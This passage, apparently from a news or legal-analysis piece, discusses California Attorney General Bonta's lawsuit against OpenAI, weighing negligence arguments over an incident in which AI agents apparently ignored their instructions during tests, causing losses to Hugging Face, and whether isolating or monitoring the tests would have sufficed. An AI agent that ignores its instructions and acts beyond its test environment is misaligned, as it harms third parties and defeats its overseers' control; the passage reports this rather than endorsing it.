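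The first part of this reply may not help OpenAI much, because American courts have long held that an entire industry can be careless. That a problem is common is not an excuse on that ground alone. If every developer knew that agents might ignore their instructions, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. But if no developer has found a reliable solution, OpenAI could say it was as careful as anyone knew how to be. California would then have to show that ordinary precautions, such as properly isolating the tests or watching them more closely, would have been enough.

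Bonta is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay penalties and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. No court has yet ruled on his allegations. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, so it would have to bring its own claim to recover its losses.
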